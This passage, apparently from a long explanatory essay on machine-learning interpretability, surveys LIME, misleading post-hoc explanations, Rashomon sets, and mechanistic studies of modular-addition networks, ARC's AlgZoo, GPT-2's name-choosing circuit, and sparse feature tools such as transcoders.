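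A widely used method called LIME shows how people produce these summaries. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain one prediction at a time, for any model. To explain why a spam filter rejected an email, LIME makes many copies of the email with different words removed and runs the filter on each. It then looks for a simple formula that gives nearly the same results, by minimising

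Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is an altered copy, f(z) is the filter's output and g(z) is the formula's. The weight π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original email, so the formula has to be most accurate near that email. LIME also limits the number of words in the formula.

Suppose only the words "free" and "prize" matter in an email, and the filter gives it a 0.9 probability of being spam. Without "free" the probability is 0.3, without "prize" it is 0.8, and without either it is 0.2. LIME's formula would be 0.2, plus 0.6 if "free" is present, plus 0.1 if "prize" is present. This reproduces all four results and shows that "free" matters more. But if the filter reacted only when both words appeared together, no formula of this kind would fit all four results. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME may be unable to give a faithful explanation for such a model, though it can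 measure how badly the formula fits and warn the user.

Even an imperfect summary can expose a fault. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a model that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. In the training data, 99% of the posts containing "Posting" were about atheism. The researchers found this fault without a readable model, though it is the same kind of discovery as the asthma rule in the pneumonia records. Rudin's argument shows that a summary cannot replace the model, but a reliable hint may be enough for someone looking for faults.

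The danger is greater when people use a summary to decide whether a model is safe. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this with 41 law students. They first asked students which facts a model for bail decisions should and should not use. Nearly all the objections concerned race and gender, while the most popular inputs were earlier time in jail and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two popular inputs. Each student saw either this model or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to use it:

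| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The most misleading explanation agreed with the model in 98.2% of cases, because other facts about a defendant can stand in for race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that a misleading explanation can agree with the model in every case. If two columns in a table always hold the same values, the model can use one and its explanation the other, and no test on that table can detect the difference.

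Each group had only about ten students, and the researchers deliberately searched for misleading explanations. The experiment therefore shows what a dishonest seller could do, but not how often honest explanations mislead people. Still, the effect was very large, and the explanations misled students despite a high rate of agreement with the model. Letting people question the model may help. When six other students could ask for further explanations, including how the model treated people of different races, only one trusted it.

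### Why a simple model may exist

Rudin's alternative is to use a readable model from the start, which is only attractive if an accurate one exists. The Rashomon set offers a reason to expect one. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the name from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. In machine learning, the Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is close to the lowest achievable:

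loss of the model ≤ loss of the best model + θ

The number θ is the extra loss the user is willing to accept. In the Broward County example, when Angelino and colleagues limited CORELS to age and prior offences, it found a list that predicts a new arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, but it predicts no new arrest for Daniel, the 19-year-old with no record. Models with similar overall accuracy can therefore disagree about a particular person.

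*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) argues that a large Rashomon set, the set of models nearly as good as the best, probably contains a simple model. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 possible models (1%) are in this set, and that 526 of the 100,000 are simple and scattered at random. Each simple model has a 99% chance of not being in the set. The chance that none of the 526 is in it is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%, so at least one simple model is almost certainly nearly as good as the best. If the set held only 0.1% of all models, it would take 5,156 simple ones to reach the same confidence.

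Semenova and colleagues admit that real simple models are not a random sample, so they give a second argument. It assumes that every complex model has a simple one close to it, and that small changes to a model cause only small changes in its loss. If the set of good models is wide enough, it must then contain a simple one. In the random-sampling argument, "simple" means only that a model belongs to a smaller collection, which does not guarantee that a person can read it.

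Nobody can measure the Rashomon set that matters most, because it depends on how models perform on all future cases. Semenova and colleagues suggest that if several very different methods perform about equally well on the same data, the set is probably large and a readable model is worth searching for. The Broward records fit this pattern, since ten methods had almost the same accuracy.

This argument supports replacing a black box but does not help explain one, because a short rule list that predicts as well as a neural network may work differently inside.

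### Tables, pictures and language

Broward County could still be unusual. A team from the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp compared how well readable and opaque models sorted cases into categories, using nearly 100 standard datasets on subjects such as medical diagnosis, bankruptcy, pricing and shopping. The readable models were small sets of rules or simple linear formulas, and the opaque ones included methods that combine hundreds of decision trees. *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, published by INSEAD Knowledge, reports that a readable model could replace the opaque one without losing accuracy on almost 70% of the datasets. On the remaining 30% or so, the readable model was less accurate. The researchers recommend trying a readable model first and switching only if an opaque one does clearly better.

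Newer methods have produced similar results on individual datasets. A project at Tampere University in Finland uses a method that learns lists of three rules, and in 2026 it was looking for companies to try them. On a well-known set of breast tumour records, the rules were 96.4% accurate, against 97% for both random forests and XGBoost, another method that combines many trees. On a set of German loans, the rules had an F1 score of 60.7%, against 59.4% for random forests and 58.9% for XGBoost. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the bad loans and raises few false alarms. The project's team chose these examples to promote the method, so they show that three rules can sometimes compete but are weak evidence of how often they do.

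Readers can also misread even three rules. The tumour rules use grades for "uniformity of cell size" and "uniformity of cell shape". In the project's description, a high size grade means very uniform cells, but a high shape grade means irregular ones. Higher grades in this dataset actually mean more abnormal cells, so the description of size is backwards, and a doctor who relied on it would misunderstand a rule only a few words long.

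Readable models have two advantages in all these comparisons. The columns already have meanings, because someone decided in advance that age, prior offences or cell size might matter and recorded them. The outcomes are also often noisy. Two people of the same age with the same record may behave differently after release, and if nothing in the table distinguishes them, no model can predict both correctly. Under these conditions, a more complicated model can improve little on a simple one. INSEAD Knowledge gives a similar explanation for why simple trading rules succeed on financial data.

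A readable model can even improve accuracy when people use it to correct their data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the records included cable accounts from the 1890s. When the data stayed the same, the accuracy of different methods varied by at most 1%. Larger gains came from reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again, and the most accurate models this produced were simple.

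These advantages largely disappear with images, sound and text. A single pixel means nothing, so a rule such as "if pixel 4,017 is dark, predict a tumour" would be readable but useless. INSEAD Knowledge accepts that black boxes may be superior for such data and are sometimes the only feasible option, as in face recognition or chatbots. Rudin agrees that neural networks have made major gains in computer vision, but thinks designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy, for instance by making a model compare each new case with past ones. A person could then check whether the comparison made sense, though how the network judges two images similar might remain opaque.

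Explanations fitted afterwards are also weaker here. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer, but it doesn't show how the network used them. Rudin shows two such maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same.

Finding meaningful columns is only one of the difficulties with language. The Broward rule list can be short because age and a few facts about a person's record provide most of the predictive information in the available data, whereas a language model needs a huge store of facts to continue a text. The results from tables give no reason to think that a few rules could do this, so researchers who want readable language models have instead tried changing how they train the networks.

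## Small networks taken apart: modular addition and AlgZoo

Researchers can also leave the training unchanged and look for a readable mechanism in a network that already works. Arithmetic suits this because the correct rule is known and a computer can test a small network on every possible input. In the best-known case, Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to do modular addition, then worked out its method from its weights and activations (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023).

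### Adding with angles

Modular addition works like a clock. Seven hours after 9 o'clock it is 4 o'clock, because the count starts again at 12. In other words, 9 + 7 equals 4 modulo 12, because dividing 16 by 12 leaves a remainder of 4. Nanda and colleagues used 113 instead of 12. Their network received two numbers from 0 to 112 and had to output the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. It received each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4.

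The one-layer network had four attention heads, 512 neurons and more than 220,000 parameters. Its training data covered 30% of the 12,769 possible questions.

During training, the network came to represent each number as a set of angles. On a 12-hour clock face, each hour is 30° further round than the last. This is frequency 1. At frequency 5, each hour is five times as far round, so 1 is at 150°, 2 is at 300°, and 3 is at 450°, which is the same direction as 90°. The network adds the angles for the two inputs, a and b, and compares the total with the angle for each candidate answer c. In simplified form, the score for c is

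score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Here p is the modulus (12 or 113), 2π is a full turn, and the sum covers a few frequencies k. A cosine is 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and smaller otherwise. For the right answer every term is therefore 1, and the network picks the candidate with the highest score. These are the scores for 9 + 7 on the clock:

| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Total |
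|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 or 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 8 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 9 or 11 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer, 4, beats 3 and 5 by only 0.13. This is risky because the network's calculations are approximate. Training also rewards the network for giving the right answer a high probability, which requires a larger lead. Frequency 5 moves 3 and 5 far from 4, although it brings 9 and 11 close. Only 4 scores high at both frequencies, so its lead in the total grows to 1.

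The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle, and can combine them with a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For 9 and 7 at frequency 1, the angles are 270° and 210°, and the rule gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5. That is the cosine of both 120°, the position of 4 on the clock, and 240°, the position of 8. To tell 4 from 8, the network also needs the sine, which a similar rule gives.

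### Testing the account

Nanda and colleagues noticed that activity throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. Five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) accounted for nearly all of this pattern. The network scores 113 candidate answers for each question, which makes about 1.4 million scores across all questions. The formula above, with one adjustable multiplier per frequency, explained 95% of the variation in these scores.

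Ablation gave stronger evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing all the other frequencies cut it by 70%. The account also implies that the neurons pass on their results through only ten channels, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those channels halved the loss. Removing them and keeping everything else raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the loss from giving every answer the same probability (4.73).

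The account also fitted individual neurons. Of the 512 neurons, 433 responded mainly to a single frequency. Replacing their activations with values from a formula raised the loss by only 3% and did not affect accuracy. The network had so many neurons for ten waves that it had little need for superposition. Ablation on the 6502 chip had shown which transistors mattered but not what they did. Here the researchers could use ablation to test a specific hypothesis about what each frequency contributed.

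The account also explained the network's late improvement on new questions, which researchers call grokking. The network soon answered every training question correctly, but it failed on new ones until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy climbed to nearly 100%. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the network memorised the training questions during the first 1,400 passes and then gradually built the circular method over the next 8,000. Its answers to new questions improved only afterwards, as a penalty on large weights removed what it had memorised. From the answers alone, the network could seem to have discovered the rule suddenly.

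This mechanism nearly meets the four requirements. Anyone can inspect it, it fits on one line, it reproduces the network's answers, and a person with a calculator can work out any score. But the researchers described the neurons' inputs and outputs without showing how the neurons compute one from the other. They also warn that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use more circuits to solve much harder tasks.

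### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. They called Nanda and colleagues' method the Clock. It requires multiplication, which attention can supply. In some networks, they fixed the attention so that it always gave both numbers equal weight. These networks learned a different method, which they named the Pizza.

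A Pizza network also places the numbers on circles, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 and 7 add up to 16, which is the same as 4, and the point halfway between them lies inside the circle in the direction of 8. The numbers 3 and 1 also add up to 4, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 2. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on the straight line from 8 to 2. Each of the other answers has its own line, and together the lines cut the clock face like a pizza. To find the answer, the network in effect doubles the direction of the midpoint, so 2 and 8 both give 4.

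This method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 11 and 5 is the exact centre, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although one pair adds up to 4 and the other to 8. The Pizza score therefore has an extra factor:

score(c) = Σ |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

At frequency 1, the factor is 0.87 for 9 and 7. For 11 and 5 it is 0, so every answer gets the same score. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly opposite.

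Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the methods apart. When they reduced the Pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, as the formula predicts, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The Pizza network was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are often not opposite on another. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

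Someone who knew only that the network could add would not have predicted these failures. Both intact networks add correctly, so they also illustrate Braitenberg's point that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and some that used more complicated methods without circles. Small changes to a network's width or attention could switch it from one method to another.

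### What the neurons do

Zhong and colleagues knew that the neurons in a Pizza network double the direction of the midpoint, but only because they had tried every possible input. The earlier studies had not explained how the neurons do this. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the neurons use numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up the areas of narrow rectangles.

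Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The network's weights set its width, and its height depends on the inputs and the candidate answer. Leaving aside the extra Pizza factor, the exact area under the curve is

⅔ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

which is the Clock score multiplied by a constant. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the rectangles missed the exact area by 3–5%. They also trained 150 others. In 100 of the 151 networks, every relevant neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, as the account requires. Within those 100, the error was below 10% for about four-fifths of the frequencies. The account therefore fits most of these networks well but not all of them.

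The neurons also have a weaker response at twice their main frequency. Numbers that are opposite each other at one frequency are at the same point when the frequency doubles, so this second response helps where the Pizza method is weakest. As a result, the Clock formula fitted the whole Pizza network's scores better than the Pizza formula did, explaining 98% of the variation compared with 86%.

### One description for both methods

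If a Pizza network can produce Clock-like scores, the two methods may be more alike than they seem. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that both are versions of one method based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, a number from 0 to 11 that leaves remainder 0 when divided by 4 must be 0, 4 or 8. If it also leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, it must be 4, because 0 and 8 leave remainders 0 and 2.

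Waves can do the same job. On the 12-hour clock, frequency 3 puts 0, 4 and 8 at the same point, and frequency 4 does the same for 1, 4, 7 and 10. A prime number such as 113 has no factors besides 1 and itself, so it can't produce exact groups like these. But any frequency still puts some numbers near each other, as frequency 1 did with 3, 4 and 5, and frequency 5 did with 4, 9 and 11. The right answer is the one number that belongs to every group. McCracken and colleagues call these looser groups approximate cosets, and they found neurons that respond to them in networks of several designs, with one to four layers.

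They also prove that a few frequencies are enough, because the number required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For p = 113, four frequencies chosen at random give at least an even chance that the correct answer will score higher than every other answer by more than 0.1 per frequency. For a modulus ten times as large, six frequencies are enough.

A second paper from largely the same team, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), disputes whether the Clock exists in trained networks. The team trained hundreds of networks with learned attention, fixed attention or none, and examined all the neurons of each frequency as a group. The supposed Clocks, including one that Zhong and colleagues had published, had the same flat disc of midpoints as the Pizzas. Networks that received the two numbers side by side kept a separate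 circle for each, but flattening that shape produces the disc.

If this is right, the 2023 account was partly wrong about the intermediate steps of the calculation, although it had passed demanding tests. The first layer of neurons receives the sum of a wave that depends on a and a wave that depends on b, not their product. The formula for the final scores still holds, because more than one calculation can produce it. Even in a network this small, an account can predict the output very well without describing every intermediate step correctly.

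The evidence for the circle itself is stronger. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found it and calls it a robust regularity. McCracken and colleagues report that the simplest networks use every available frequency, about half as many as there are numbers, and that adding a second layer or a learned representation of the inputs reduces this to a handful, but they do not know why.

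### From an explanation to a guarantee

An explanation that passes several tests may still have gaps, so researchers need a way to measure how much of a network it covers. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn an explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. A good explanation makes the proof shorter because it removes the need to check every input. Where the explanation has gaps, the proof has to assume the worst case, which lowers the guaranteed figure. *Evaluating Explanations* points out that this method can assess any account of a network's causal mechanism, however researchers arrived at it.

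Gross and colleagues tried it on a simpler task than modular addition. They trained 151 transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention head and no neurons, and on average they were right 99.92% of the time. To find the largest, the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and copies whatever it attends to.

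The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible sequences, without using the mechanism. A shorter proof uses the fact that an attention head blends its inputs. For example, if the network outputs 50 whenever the other numbers are 31 and 12s, and also whenever they are 31 and 7s, then it must output 50 for the sequence 12, 50, 7, 31. The proof therefore has to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs use more of the mechanism, such as the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size.

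| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism to check fewer cases | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one algebraic refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs guaranteed lower accuracy. The networks were just as accurate in every row, so the fall in guaranteed accuracy from 99.92% to 70.2% reflects what the explanation leaves out. Among short proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was higher for networks that fitted the proposed mechanism more closely. The guarantee can therefore be used to measure how faithful an explanation is.

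The main obstacle was small, unexplained irregularities in the weights. In practice these mostly cancel out, but a proof cannot rely on this unless someone can show why. For example, 100 unrelated errors of 0.01 typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case to 1. Several tables of weights multiply together to determine the attention. When Gross and colleagues replaced each table with a simple approximation, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists for why the combined error stays small.

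Yip and colleagues had the same difficulty with modular addition. The rectangles in their main network were off by 3–5%, but the best limit they could prove on this error without trying every input was 48–70%. Any limit below 100% shows that the explanation carries some information. To prove a tighter limit, they would have needed to know how errors in neighbouring rectangles offset each other.

### AlgZoo's standard of understanding

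Gross and colleagues suggested that researchers might settle for estimates of what typically happens, instead of proofs about the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, works on such estimates. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, as a challenge to people who hope to understand neural networks completely. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and the largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32.

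Under ARC's strict standard, explaining why a network performs well means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. A single neuron shows how this can work. Suppose it has two inputs, weights of 0.5 and −1 and no bias, and turns negative totals into 0. If the inputs are independent and each follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, their weighted total also follows a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 1), or about 1.12. The average activation is then 1.12/√(2π), or about 0.45. Sampling would take more than 4,000 random inputs to give an answer typically within 0.01 of this.

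ARC's practical test is whether an estimate is as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets the same goal. To decide whether it fully understands a network, ARC measures surprise in bits. An explanation adds surprise each time it relies on a fact about the weights that could easily have been otherwise. A fact with a one-in-two chance of being true adds one bit, and a fact with a one-in-1,024 chance adds ten. Any accuracy that the explanation fails to predict adds more. ARC considers its understanding full if the total is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training used to produce the network. A long list of unexplained coincidences would fail this test, even if it predicted the accuracy perfectly.

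### Finding the second-largest number

ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the numbers one at a time and carry forward the activations of a few neurons. With only two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller, and ARC wrote down a perfect network for this case by hand. It has two neurons, u and v, which start at 0. For each new number x, the network computes

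new u = v − u + x

new v = u − v − x

and turns negative results into 0. If the list is 3, 5, then u is 3 and v is 0 after the first number. After the second, u is 0 − 3 + 5 = 2, and v is 3 − 0 − 5 = −2, which becomes 0. A positive u means that the second number is larger, so the network correctly chooses the first position.

The trained version has 10 parameters with less tidy values, and it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. ARC derived this error rate from the weights. For some lists, the network multiplies the two numbers it compares by factors that differ by about one part in 2,048, so it goes wrong only when the numbers are almost equal. The explanation used about 40 bits, of which 14 were for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for four further comparisons, and 22 for two near-equalities. ARC thinks training plausibly involved about as many bits of selection, though it did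 not measure this.

The 32-parameter network handles lists of length three and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of cases, and its estimate was about as efficient as sampling. This may not amount to full understanding.

The next network ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 neurons. It takes lists of ten numbers and answers correctly 95.3% of the time. The number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the list, so ARC looked for neurons whose function it could recognise and found five. One holds the largest number so far minus the latest. Another holds the same difference but ignores the second-to-last number. After 4, 9, 6, the first neuron holds 9 − 6 = 3, and the other, which ignores the 9, holds 6 − 6 = 0. Comparing the two shows that 9 is the largest number and exceeds the second largest by 3.

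ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But the handmade network needs 22 neurons, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade one. Most of the remaining 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and the approximations become less accurate as the neurons become more complex. ARC therefore has no adequate estimate of this network's accuracy, and says that an adequate estimate as efficient as sampling would be a major research breakthrough.

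At least two people have since attempted the challenge in online discussions. One closely matched the activity of four neurons with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The other found that disabling almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy, and that the network's internal activity depended on whether the second-largest number came before or after the largest. In these discussions, neither had yet derived the network's accuracy from its weights.

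The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. Researchers could explain much more of the addition network, which has more than 220,000 parameters, than of the network that finds the second-largest number, which has 432. This is partly because ARC demands more of an explanation than Nanda and colleagues did, but the tasks also differ. The addition network repeats one method across hundreds of neurons, and mathematicians already had a well-developed theory of waves that describes it. The neurons that find the second-largest number seem to do many slightly different things, and no ready-made theory fits them.

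ARC's standard is arguably too strict to be useful. Nanda and colleagues' account explained grokking, and the Pizza formula predicted which questions a cut-down network would get wrong, yet neither required estimating accuracy from the weights alone. The standard is also looser in one respect, because an algorithm could meet it by producing good estimates in a way no person can follow. ARC itself says that "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach. ARC's strongest argument is that an estimate based on the weights might reveal rare failures that random tests miss. A network that fails on one input in a million will almost certainly pass a thousand random tests.

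ARC has since beaten sampling, but only on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) extends the single-neuron calculation above by tracking the averages, spreads and more detailed statistics of the activations from one layer to the next. For wide networks with random weights, this method estimates the average output more accurately than sampling does with the same amount of computing. In its summary of the work, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC calls this part of a "base case" and expects trained networks to be much harder.

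## Tracing circuits in GPT-2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku

Language models are far larger than the networks in AlgZoo, and researchers who study them usually aim for less than ARC does. They pick one behaviour and look for a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that produces it. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

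### A circuit for choosing a name

The right continuation is "Mary". A person could find it by listing the names so far (Mary, John, John), crossing out the repeated name and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 small does roughly this with its attention heads. The model has 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers.

They traced the circuit backwards from the output. For each head, they ran the model on the sentence but replaced what the head sends directly to the output with what it would have sent if the sentence had contained three other names. If this cut Mary's lead over John, the head mattered. They then searched in the same way for the heads that supply those heads, and so on towards the start. In the order in which the model works, the main steps are these:

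1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads find the first "John" and pass on its position. Other heads reach the same result by a longer route. One marks "went" as the word that came after "John", and another, called an induction head, uses that mark to find the place again from the second "John".
2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pick up this information and turn the next group of heads away from "John". They pass on both the name and its position, and the position has more effect.
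3. Also at "to", name mover heads copy an earlier name to the output. With "John" suppressed, they give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average.

A language model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Across many sentences of this kind, the right name scored 3.56 points higher than the wrong one, making it about 35 times as likely. To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences containing three different names. The difference fell to about 3.1 points, 87% of its original size.

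The circuit has 26 attention heads. Each matters only at certain words, so together they make up 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a word position. This figure excludes the neurons, which Wang and colleagues kept running throughout. Disabling any single neuron layer except the first did little harm, but the model could not do the task with every layer after the first disabled. The researchers did not work out what these later layers contribute.

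Surprisingly, ablating all the name mover heads at once reduced the lead by only 5%, because backup heads that do not normally supply the name took over. Someone who relied on ablation alone, as in the first tests on the 6502 chip, might have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout produced the backup heads. This training technique randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

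Because of the backups, a circuit can score well and still leave out parts that the model uses. The researchers therefore disabled the same heads in the circuit and in the whole model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The two did behave alike when the researchers chose the heads at random or by type. But by searching deliberately, they found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit's lead and the model's lead differ by as much as 3.09 points, nearly the whole original lead.

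The circuit did help the researchers predict a mistake. If the model finds the right name by rejecting the repeated one, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. They added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before John gives something away, so that both names appeared twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated John's name instead. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these passages without the circuit, and that they do not fully understand how the model processes them.

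The circuit does fairly well on the four requirements for an explanatory mechanism. Researchers can inspect its heads, and the three steps are short enough to remember and good enough to predict some new cases. The circuit is weakest on sufficiency, because the heads produce the behaviour only together with neurons that nobody has explained.

### What the 87% depends on

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes to the method. They tried replacing each head's output with its output on one other sentence instead of an average. They also tried cutting the connections between parts instead of disabling whole heads, and disabling parts at every word instead of only at the words where the circuit does not use them. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit alone favoured the right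 name more strongly than the whole model did. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning it favoured the wrong name. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, which cut connections at specific words, had a median well over 100%.

The circuit's score also depends on whether the researcher averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the right name leads by 1 point on one sentence and 5 on another in the whole model, and by 2 and 4 in the circuit. The average lead is 3 in both, so the circuit scores 100%. But calculating a percentage for each sentence gives 200% and 80%, which average to 140%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by calculating the percentages first, and found that the circuit matched the model well on average but poorly on many individual sentences.

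These differences arise partly because each kind of ablation removes different information. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything the head contributes, including any sign that a name should come next. Replacing the output with an average over similar sentences keeps that sign and removes only the information about which name it should be. A circuit therefore needs to include the parts that detect that a name is due if it is tested with zeros, but not if it is tested with averages.

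Miller and colleagues confirmed this on two tiny transformers whose workings were already known, because other researchers had compiled them from written programs. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to miss some of the right connections. When Miller and colleagues defined the right connections using the same kind of ablation as the methods, all three found the circuits perfectly. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless researchers also describe the ablation. The evidence for what each head does depends less on the choice of ablation, because it also includes which words the head attends to and what it copies.

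### Three features in two dimensions

The neurons that Wang and colleagues left aside are hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Superposition, in which features overlap, would explain why. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) note in *Unboxing the Black Box* that researchers formally define a feature as a direction in the space of a network's activations, and there can be more directions than neurons.

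Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to store three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature an arrow of length 1 in a plane, with the arrows 120° apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are present, the stored numbers are the sum of their arrows. A later part of the network can test for a feature by multiplying each stored number by the matching number in that feature's arrow and adding the results. If it sets negative totals to zero, a positive total means the feature is present.

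| Features present | Stored numbers | Test for A | Test for B | Test for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is present, only its own test gives a positive total, so two numbers can represent three features. When two are present, only their tests give positive totals, but at half the strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel out and the information is lost. The scheme works if the features rarely occur together, which is plausible for language, since any one sentence is about very few of the things sentences can be about. But the first number changes for all three features, much like a polysemantic neuron.

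Researchers separate overlapping features by training a second network on the activations of the first. One kind, the sparse autoencoder, has many more units than the original layer has neurons. It learns to rebuild the layer's activations from those units, while a penalty keeps most of the units at zero. The penalty matters because the units can describe the same activations in several ways. In the example, equal amounts of the three arrows cancel out, so (1, 0) could be A at strength 1, or A at 1.5 with B and C at 0.5 each. The strengths add up to 1 in the first description and 2.5 in the second, so the first has the smaller penalty.

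Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from features of this kind instead of heads and neurons. A sparse autoencoder shows which features are present, but not how a layer of neurons turned earlier features into later ones. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that a typical feature combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear rule, which makes it hard to trace a circuit through them. They used a transcoder, which learns to produce the layer's output from its input using its own sparse units, so researchers can follow the few active units and ignore the neurons. Both tools rest on the assumption that neurons are a poor place to look for features, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

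### From a prompt to an attribution graph

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic used transcoders to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model, arrives at particular answers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the findings. The researchers trained a transcoder with 30 million features, each of which reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. On average, about 235 features are active for each token. Replacing Haiku's neurons with the transcoder produces a "replacement model" whose parts people can often name.

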